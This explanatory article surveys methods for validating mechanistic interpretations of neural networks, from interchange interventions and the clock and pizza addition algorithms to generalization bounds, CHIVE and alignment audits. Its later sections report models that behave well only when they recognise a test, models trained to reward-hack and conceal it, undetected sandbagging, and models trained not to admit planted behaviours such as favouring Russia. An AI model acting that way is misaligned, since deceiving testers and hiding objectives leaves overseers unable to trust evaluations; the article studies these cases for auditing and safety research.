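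The researchers first looked for circuits that reproduce the network's answers on their own, and found 85. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent readings of its units as logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Then they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it would pass every swap test. They tried only two of the 56 XOR algorithms on their list and found 159 perfect placements, including some for both.

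The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms, as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Sparsity couldn't single out one explanation, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more unit.

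These counts partly reflect how little the tests could show. XOR has four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, which makes only 16 combinations of base and source. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. When they trained one network on several logical functions at once, giving the same units more to do, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so the problem isn't limited to XOR. They don't claim that the problem must be as bad in large language models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear there should show why.

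### Tests of one hypothesis that disagree

Researchers who agree on a hypothesis and on where its variables are in the network can still reach different verdicts if they test it differently. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2023) compared interchange interventions with two related methods, causal scrubbing, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and locally consistent abstractions, Jenner's own proposal.

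| Method | What the tester changes | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange interventions | the same variable in the network and the algorithm | the two final outputs |
| Causal scrubbing | the network only, with swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true | the network's output before and after |
| Locally consistent abstractions | the input to a single step | the result of that step in the network and in the algorithm |

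Causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. Suppose someone claims that network B finds the sum of two digits, adds 1 and reports the result. This is false, since the network outputs 7 for 3 + 4. But scrubbing swaps hidden states only between inputs with the same sum, such as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5, and these swaps don't change the network's outputs. The claim therefore passes scrubbing, although it fails every interchange trial. Scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because it also replaces the activations of every part that is unimportant under the hypothesis. An interchange test leaves those parts as they were, so it may miss that one of them matters.

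Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing are both weak in that they compare only final outputs. In the extreme case of a network that always gives the same answer, any algorithm that ends in that answer will pass, whatever its internal steps. Jenner and colleagues call such steps "hallucinated circuits". A full causal abstraction would also satisfy the local test and the interchange test. Otherwise, Jenner and colleagues think that for any two of these methods, each probably accepts some explanations that the other rejects, though they had not written out a counterexample for every pair. A researcher who reports that a hypothesis "passed" therefore has to say which test it passed.

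### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is probably the task whose mechanism researchers know best. It is addition on a clock face, so on a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which takes apart a small one-layer network trained on this task. They concluded that it works in three steps:

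1. It turns each number a into a position on several clock faces, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. Each face has its own k, and the network uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the positions of a and b with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), adds up the results from the five faces, and picks the c with the highest total.

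A cosine is largest when the angle is 0, so the right answer scores 1 on every face and 5 in total. On any one face, two wrong answers score about 0.998 because they are one step away. Those two answers differ from face to face, so the total separates them from the right answer.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can also learn a different method. They named Nanda's algorithm the clock. When they fixed the network's attention so that it always weighted the two numbers equally, it learned an algorithm they called the pizza, which averages the two positions instead of multiplying them.

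An ordinary 12-hour clock shows why that can work. The numbers 1 and 3 add up to 4, and the midpoint between them lies in the direction of 2. So does the midpoint between 0 and 4, though it is closer to the centre. The numbers 9 and 7 add up to 16, which is also 4 on the clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 8. All these midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, and every other total has its own line, so the network can compute the total from the line. The method fails for 11 and 5, which also make 4 but sit opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. Networks avoid this problem by using several clock faces, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one face usually aren't on another.

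Both kinds of network add correctly and eventually compute the total, so neither measuring accuracy nor swapping the total between two inputs would distinguish them. But the two algorithms differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. In the clock, the right answer's score doesn't depend on the difference between a and b. In the pizza, each face multiplies the score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards 0 as the numbers approach opposite positions. A researcher can therefore tell the two apart by keeping a + b fixed, varying a − b, and measuring the score. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several algorithms in parallel, so evidence that a network uses the clock doesn't show that it uses nothing else.

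### Checking every step

If comparing outputs is too weak, the natural remedy is to compare the steps in between as well. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn this into four conditions, which they call axioms. The researcher divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps and supplies two translations, one from activations to the algorithm's variables and one back again. Each condition has to hold on all but a small share ε of the inputs:

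- Prefix equivalence: after any number of steps, the network's translated state equals the state the algorithm has reached from the same input.
- Component equivalence: starting from the network's translated state, one step of the algorithm gives the same result as one step of the network.
- Prefix replaceability: the network gives the same final answer if the algorithm does all the steps up to some point and the network does the rest.
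- Component replaceability: the network gives the same final answer if the algorithm does one step in the middle.

Component equivalence is close to Jenner's local test. The prefix conditions are there because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps fails on 3% of inputs, the whole algorithm could fail on as many as 30%, even though each step looks fine when tested alone.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the conditions on a small network that decides, with 99.76% accuracy, whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables. They concluded that the first layer reads the clauses and that 34 units in the second layer then test the 32 possible choices. If any of these units fires, the answer is yes. They described the units in two ways. In the simple version, each unit has a list of choices and fires if the formula holds under any of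 them. The more complicated version used decision trees, which can also express that some choices make a unit less likely to fire.

| Description of the units | Wrong about which units fire | Changes the network's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The figures are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals. The simple description predicts the final answer better and the internal state much worse, so a tester who looked only at outputs would have chosen it. These results also depend on the translation back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to define "firing" but set every firing unit to 2. Without this boost, the share of changed answers rose to 13.5% for the simple lists and 24.9% for the decision trees.

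Palumbo and colleagues then applied the conditions to Nanda's network, since the original study had offered evidence resembling the two component conditions but not the prefix ones. The clock algorithm matched perfectly on the test inputs. But sines and cosines are continuous, so they had to decide when two states count as equal. For the second step, they counted states as equal if they had the same effect on everything after them. When they compared the states rounded to one decimal place, equality failed on every input. They acknowledge that the looser standard brings the internal check closer to a comparison of outputs, which the conditions were supposed to improve on. The results support the clock as an account of what the network's second step contributes to its answer, but not as a description of its activations. A useful control would be to check whether the clock fails the same test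 on a network that uses the pizza algorithm.

### When no single algorithm fits

Networks trained only on modular addition may give a misleading picture of how language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several language models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general procedure. Each unit in a small set responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that fit it. No single unit determines the answer, but the combined effect of enough units does.

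Later work found more orderly methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. Anthropic reported the same year that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that determines that it ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the 1, the method children learn at school.

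Heuristic and clock accounts of how a model adds may describe the same thing at different levels. A unit that responds to every answer ending in 5 looks like a heuristic by itself, but ten such units, one for each final digit, together represent the answer modulo 10, like a clock face with ten hours. Whether the model has "an algorithm" for addition then depends on whether the units work together on all inputs or only most, which we can't determine by listing the units.

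*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) offers a way to handle networks that follow an algorithm only some of the time. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and compared several partial algorithms, such as one that adds the first two numbers before the third. In the early layers the three numbers were still separate, and by the last layer only the total remained. In between, no informative algorithm had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Pîslar and colleagues ask what to conclude if 70% of swaps succeed, since the algorithm could be mostly right or completely misleading.

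Their answer is to assign different inputs to different algorithms. Inputs that fit none of them go to a trivial algorithm, which has a single variable for the final answer and always passes, like the whole-layer swap on network B. They call the share of inputs that don't need the trivial algorithm the strength of the explanation. A researcher can always raise IIA by explaining fewer inputs, and reporting the strength makes this trade-off visible. On a second task, with logical expressions and 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm with a perfect IIA covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination of two covered 75% and another 88%. If an IIA of 80% was good enough, single algorithms already covered every input, so combining them made no difference.

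The method sorts inputs by which swaps succeed. It uses every possible input, so none are left for checking the split, and the resulting groups need not follow any rule that a person could state. Saying "the network adds the first two numbers first on these 600 inputs" is more accurate than claiming this for all inputs. But unless someone can say what the 600 have in common, the explanation can't be used to predict how the network handles an input outside the list. The same researchers' example of a combined algorithm does use a rule, with one procedure for small first numbers and others for larger ones, and that kind of hypothesis can be tested.

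### Does there have to be one right answer?

Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that many explanations pass. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network, and two incompatible ones can both do that. They mention classical mechanics, which physicists can write in terms of forces, a Lagrangian or a Hamiltonian. These forms describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. On the pragmatic view, Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov and colleagues is fair, because a direction that reliably changes the output is useful whatever the network normally does with it.

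Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, took a similar position in a December 2025 post called *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from concrete safety problems, tries the simplest method first, and measures progress on tasks where success is easy to check. The change is notable because Nanda had worked out the clock algorithm, one of the most complete reverse-engineering results. Part of the argument for the new approach is that researchers can mistake a plausible story about a network for understanding, and requiring a method to beat simple alternatives on a real task gives them a way to find out.

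Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that full understanding is worth pursuing because it is more likely to hold up when the situation changes and lets researchers tell apart different causes of the same worrying behaviour. He also disputed that the field had stalled, pointing to models that OpenAI had trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, whose circuits are much smaller and easier to check. A critic could answer that this work shows how to build understandable networks but doesn't help much with the ones already in use.

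The comparison with mechanics fits networks imperfectly. The versions of classical mechanics agree about every possible experiment, whereas rival explanations of a network have usually agreed only on the tests that someone has run. The clock and pizza algorithms give the same sums but differ in how the score changes with a − b. A better experiment can often decide between explanations like these, so researchers have no reason to settle for both.

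How much this matters depends on the safety claim. The loan developer doesn't need a unique explanation. Some passing explanations can subtract the debt first and others can compute a ratio, as long as they all use only income and debt. A passing explanation that uses the postcode would be a problem. The developer can't list every explanation of a large model, as Méloux and colleagues did for their tiny ones, but can write down an algorithm that uses the postcode and search for it with the same kind of map, the same effort and the same tests. If that algorithm also passes, the first result doesn't support the claim about race, however high its IIA. If it fails, the developer still has to check that the same search finds the postcode in a copy of the model trained to use it.

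Predicting and controlling the model's decisions would not settle the question either. Postcode and income are correlated, so an explanation based on income alone could predict nearly every decision of a model that also uses postcode. The applicants who matter most are those whose income and postcode favour different decisions, and a test set drawn from past applications may contain very few of them.

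## Which test best supports predictions about new inputs?

The loan developer also needs to know how the model will treat future applicants. The most direct way to find out is to give the model new inputs and count the failures. This is called a generalization test, and it is the only kind described so far that yields a failure rate.

Suppose n independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

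(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%, and one failure would raise it to about 0.16%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer needs three million trials without a failure.

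### What a clean run leaves out

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester writes 30 requests and rewords each one 100 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the 3,000 trials count as only 30, and the bound is nearly 10%.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose 1% of the requests to a released model are in a language that the trials didn't include. The trials provide no information about those requests, so the bound has to allow for the model failing on all of them. This raises the bound on the overall failure rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

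An error bound from random trials doesn't apply to inputs chosen by someone who wants the system to fail. Network A, which compares two numbers, has the extra unit introduced earlier, which forces the output to 1 whenever y is exactly 7,777. A thousand random pairs tested without an error correctly bound the error rate on such pairs at 0.3%, but anyone who knows the number can still choose inputs that produce a wrong answer.

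More trials don't help if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose one model always refuses dangerous requests, and another refuses them only when the prompt looks like a test. Both pass all 3,000 trials, so a clean run has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, and the ratio would still be 1 after three million. Testers can make their prompts look more like real use, but they can't easily rule out a remaining difference that the model could detect.

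Knowing the network's mechanism might fill these gaps by showing what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried. But according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), detecting generalization failures is still a significant challenge for interpretability. One difficulty is that researchers usually work out a mechanism from familiar inputs.

### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

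Researchers often simplify a network to make it readable, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained small language models on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, each of which must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

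Friedman and colleagues then compressed the states that the second attention layer uses to decide which earlier positions to read. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the original's accuracy.

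Another simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the layer read only its top-ranked position, the simplified model matched the original on every test set except the one with strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75% right.

The compression probably kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, and lost finer ones that matter on harder strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example, a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only its two strongest directions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it performed at chance on the hard one until at least four directions were kept.

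Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models on Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. One head seemed to help the models repeat names from earlier in the code. Simplifying that head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no such gap, so not every change of input exposes the problem. These models were small, and the gaps may be a different size in current systems.

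Ablation on familiar inputs can mislead too, as Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets, on data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires a string to have as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string "))((" satisfies only the first rule.

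All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they gave different answers for strings like this one. A few used neither rule on the new strings and based their answers only on the first symbol, a shortcut that would have caused many mistakes on the familiar strings. A part of the network with no visible effect on familiar inputs may therefore determine the answer on new ones.

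In some networks, Li and colleagues found attention heads that tracked where a string broke the nesting rule. Networks in which a head did this on familiar strings usually followed the rule on new strings. But most of these heads were of a type that hindered rule-following. When they ablated attention in networks with this type of head, by making every head read all positions equally, accuracy under the nesting rule rose. So the presence of these heads predicted rule-following on new strings even though most of them hindered it.

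The same ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues could make their prediction because they had hundreds of networks whose behaviour on new strings they could check. A developer with one large model has no comparable set of networks to learn from. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and that interpretable patterns will be harder to find in realistic settings.

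### Checking the mechanism on each new input

For each new input, Huang and colleagues check whether the network still uses the mechanism found on familiar inputs. They begin with an algorithm that earlier research proposed and verified for the task, and use distributed alignment search to find where the network stores the algorithm's variables. They also need a set of familiar inputs with known answers, which they call the verified set.

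In the Mary-and-John task, the key variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then works like this:

1. Run the network on the new sentence and note its answer. Suppose it answers "Mary", the first name.
2. Save the part of the network's state that stands for the variable.
3. Run the network on a verified sentence whose answer is the second name, and overwrite the same part of the state with the saved one.
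4. Check whether the network now answers with the verified sentence's first name, as it should if the saved state means "first".
5. Repeat with other verified sentences. The share of matches is the score, and a low score predicts that the answer to the new sentence is wrong.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a single source input. The tester doesn't need an answer key for the new sentence, because they can infer the variable's value from the network's own answer. But a network that stores "second" by mistake, and answers accordingly, can still get a high score.

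Their other method, value probing, needs no swaps. The tester trains a linear classifier on the verified set to read the variable's value from the same part of the state. For a new input, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If it gives "first" a probability of 98%, the tester trusts the network's answer. If the top probability is only 55%, the state lies near the boundary between the two values, and the tester expects an error. Value probing takes less compute because it can run before the network has written its answer.

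Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't require identifying a mechanism. Confidence scores use the probability the network gives to its own answer. Ordinary probes are classifiers trained on activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. They evaluated each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

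The tests used a Llama model with eight billion parameters on five tasks, each with two changes to the input. Besides the Mary-and-John sentences, the tasks were judging whether a price lies between two bounds, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. The table gives results for seven of the ten changes and omits typing errors in the price question, reworded Mary-and-John sentences, and new labels for the multiple-choice options.

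| Task and change | Network's accuracy, before and after | Best confidence score or ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Mary-and-John: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.858 | 0.931 |
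| Multiple choice: a distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, with an average AUC-ROC 13.84% higher than that of the earlier methods. It also usually beat value probing. Its advantage held as the inputs became harder. In one version of the cities task, the prompt contained two worked examples from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the network was 89% accurate and confidence scored 0.903. With examples from Suriname, accuracy dropped to 72% and confidence scored 0.693, while counterfactual simulation scored about 0.93 in both cases.

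IIA and predictive power generally rose together, but some states in early layers had high IIA and still predicted errors poorly. This is probably because the network computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. High IIA on familiar inputs therefore does not guarantee that a variable will help predict failures.

The method requires someone to have already verified at least part of a mechanism and collected labelled examples. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the known mechanism covers only the choice of an option, it did no better than confidence on familiar inputs. It predicts whether an answer to a defined task is correct, but many safety claims concern behaviour with no answer key. On the Harry Potter task, which comes closest to such a claim, the method did slightly better once and worse once.

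Huang and colleagues also used test sets in which half the answers were wrong. Errors in a released system may be much rarer, which would make a warning harder to interpret. The tester can score a new input only after running the network on it, so the method can flag an answer as it is produced but can't show in advance that a whole class of inputs is safe.

### Reading activations without a hypothesis

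No one has verified the algorithm behind most behaviours that worry developers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether general-purpose tools for reading activations help in such cases. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, looks for surprising behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to find out what caused it.

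In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the pipeline renamed the parameters a and b, the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the error.

CHIVE collects many such cases. The researchers took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 identified unexpected behaviours and tested about 10 to 15 prompt edits for each. Another model judged how often each behaviour occurred, using one fixed question per behaviour. The researchers turned the edits into claims that a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour's rate. A claim counted as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage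 points and as false if it changed by at most 15.

They then removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once, and edits whose effect didn't reappear when an agent repeated them from a description. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma. The main results were the same without these filters.

An AI agent then read the original conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

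- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

The table shows the AUC-ROC of three different agents on the Gemma claims.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
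|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation alone, and two clearly lowered Gemini's score. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. For Opus on the Gemma claims, Karvonen and colleagues also tried several limits on the number of tool calls and the amount of text returned. At every setting, the score with a tool was between 0.012 below and 0.004 above the score without one, and chance could explain each of these differences. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

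The agents did use what they read. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe what the model represents but not what causes what. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of causation appeared for 47% of the true claims but also for 30% of the false ones, and adding them to the agent's predictions raised the AUC-ROC by only 0.001.

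A plausible description can mislead. In one example, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Changing it eliminated the behaviour. Without the autoencoder, the agent had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

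Such tools had helped in earlier audits, where researchers had planted an unusual tendency in a model through narrow extra training. A planted tendency tends to appear in the activations as something that isn't in the prompt. For example, to find the secret word of a model trained to hide it, an auditor can look for active concepts that the conversation never mentions. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

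In a post published with the paper, Karvonen and colleagues say their evaluation is only a stand-in for the cases that matter. Anyone who can run the model can run the edited prompt, so nobody needs a tool to predict the result. Developers use these tools on questions whose answers can't be checked this way, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. Most of the CHIVE behaviours were also simple, and more sophisticated ones may have clearer representations. But they don't find it encouraging that the tools failed where the answers could be checked, and they advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

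The researchers also trained models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models improved a lot on new cases, roughly matching Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation. To test whether a model has special access to its own workings, the researchers trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with data about Llama's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Each had apparently learned to predict itself from the record of its behaviour, which an outsider could also do.

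### Why the two studies differ

Huang and colleagues chose a variable in advance, found where the network stored it, and used swaps to confirm that it affected the answer. For a new input, they only had to check whether the variable still affected the answer. The agents in the CHIVE study had no proposed variable, so they had to work out from descriptions of activations which of many features in the prompt had caused the behaviour.

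Karvonen and colleagues also barred the agent from interventions such as swapping activations, because changing the model's internal state comes close to running the prompt edit whose outcome the agent was supposed to predict. This was reasonable for a fair comparison, but it means their result applies to reading activations and doesn't show that interventions are useless for prediction.

The two studies also used different baselines. Huang and colleagues compared their methods with confidence scores and simple classifiers, but not with a stronger model that reads the question and checks the answer. Such a model would probably do very well on tasks as easy as naming the right person in a sentence. CHIVE's agents had to improve on what a strong reader could already infer. Part of the gap between the two studies may therefore come from CHIVE's harder baseline, and nobody has yet compared counterfactual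 simulation with a reader like Opus.

A contest now under way, described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), may provide better evidence on harder tasks. Entrants receive a mathematical olympiad problem, a model that solves it, and a way of changing the problem, and must predict whether the model will usually still solve the changed versions. On a sample of the data, where guessing gives 50%, a classifier reading the model's activations reached 58% (give or take about 8 points), and one using signals of the model's confidence reached 69% (give or take about 10). The organisers plan to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026. Entrants may use a model's weights, activations and output statistics, so the organisers will need to look at how the winning methods work before concluding that they rely on knowledge of the mechanism.

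### When a mechanism should override the test

The generalization test should get the most weight whenever the developer can sample the inputs that the claim covers. It measures the behaviour itself, and the 3/n bound estimates how high the failure rate could still be after n trials with no failures. No method of reading the network's internals has been shown to predict the effect of a prompt edit better than reading the conversation does. If someone has a theory about how the model will handle Chinese names, testing the model on some Chinese names takes less effort and is more reliable than arguing from the theory.

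A mechanism that predicts a failure should override a clean test result once the developer has confirmed the failure. The thousand random pairs showed no sign of network A's extra unit, but anyone who finds the unit can set y to 7,777 and see the wrong answer. If the loan developer finds signs that the model uses postcodes, they can test it on invented applicants whose income and postcode favour different decisions. If the predicted failure doesn't occur, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete, and the clean result still holds for the inputs tested.

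Confirming a failure in this way doesn't work when the system may recognise tests, because the new input is also a test. If researchers find an internal state that seems to represent "this is a test", they can instead overwrite it with the state from an ordinary conversation and repeat the dangerous requests. If the model starts to comply, that result should outweigh any number of trials without a failure. Continued refusals are much weaker evidence, because the researchers may have found the wrong state.

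A mechanistic explanation that predicts good behaviour should never override an observed failure. If tests find no failures, the explanation can extend that result to untested inputs only if it accounts for everything that can affect the output on them. That is feasible for network A, which has so few weights that a person can read them all. For a language model, the work of Friedman and Li gives reason to doubt that an explanation drawn from familiar inputs is complete.

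For large models, it is more realistic to use a verified mechanism to check each input as it arrives and send doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, and the check flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 9 wrong answers and 99 right ones, so most warnings are false alarms. Of the 892 answers it lets through, one is wrong, which lowers the error rate from 1% to about 0.1%. These rates are hypothetical, and real ones may change with the inputs, as the AUC-ROC in the table does. The developer can measure them only by running the check on new inputs with known answers. That is also a generalization test, with the same limits on what it covers.

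## What can support a claim that a system has no hidden objective?

A developer can test whether a model names the right person in a sentence because the right name is known, but nobody knows in advance whether a system has a hidden objective. The claim that it has none is also a universal negative. One confirmed example would show that a loan-screening model uses postcodes, whereas showing that a model has no hidden objective requires ruling out every one it might have, including those nobody has thought of and those that affect its behaviour only in rare situations.

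Tests of a known task provide almost no evidence about hidden objectives. A model that secretly favours one country's interests could complete every Mary-and-John sentence correctly, by the expected mechanism and with any set of names. A model without that loyalty would do the same, so all those passes together have a likelihood ratio of 1. Asking the model whether it has a hidden objective doesn't help either, because a hidden objective is by definition one the model doesn't disclose when asked, so both models would say no.

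The remaining option is to search for a hidden objective in an alignment audit. If the search finds nothing, how strongly that supports the claim depends on how often the same search finds an objective that is there. Researchers can measure that rate by planting hidden objectives.

### Blind searches for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

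So people can find a concealed objective, at least sometimes. Four teams and one model are too few to show how often. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for that chance. The kind of objective matters too. In a later game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Auditors with black-box access, who could prompt the models and read their answers but not look inside them, couldn't identify which ones were sandbagging.

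Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't search the same model again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. It includes 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in many answers. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some of the models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

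The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents that describe the behaviour. Many models at first admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained every model not to admit it, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest. Combining the two choices gives four classes of 14 models each.

The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, is told to find a planted behaviour but not what it is. It talks to the model, uses whatever extra tool it has, and ends with ten guesses. A run succeeds if another model judges that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

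Three of the extra tools are unusual ways of prompting:

- Text completion: the model continues a piece of raw text, outside the normal chat format.
- User sampling: the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Prefilling: the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model carries on from there.

Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which a second AI model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

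| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the three prompting tools, plain | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations) | 22.3% |

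Steering is one of five tools in the study that read or alter the model's internals. With the milder training against admissions, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught from documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models taught from conversations. With the stronger training, agents did worse with these tools than without them, by 3.5 percentage points on models taught from documents and 3.8 on models taught from conversations. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that, for ordinary behaviours, tools that read activations added nothing to reading the conversation.

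Success depended at least as much on the class of model as on the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, 51.3% of runs succeeded on the easiest class and 22.2% on the hardest. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-taught classes, probably because raw text resembles the material those models learned from. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, and the four classes are the same size, so it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models taught from conversations.

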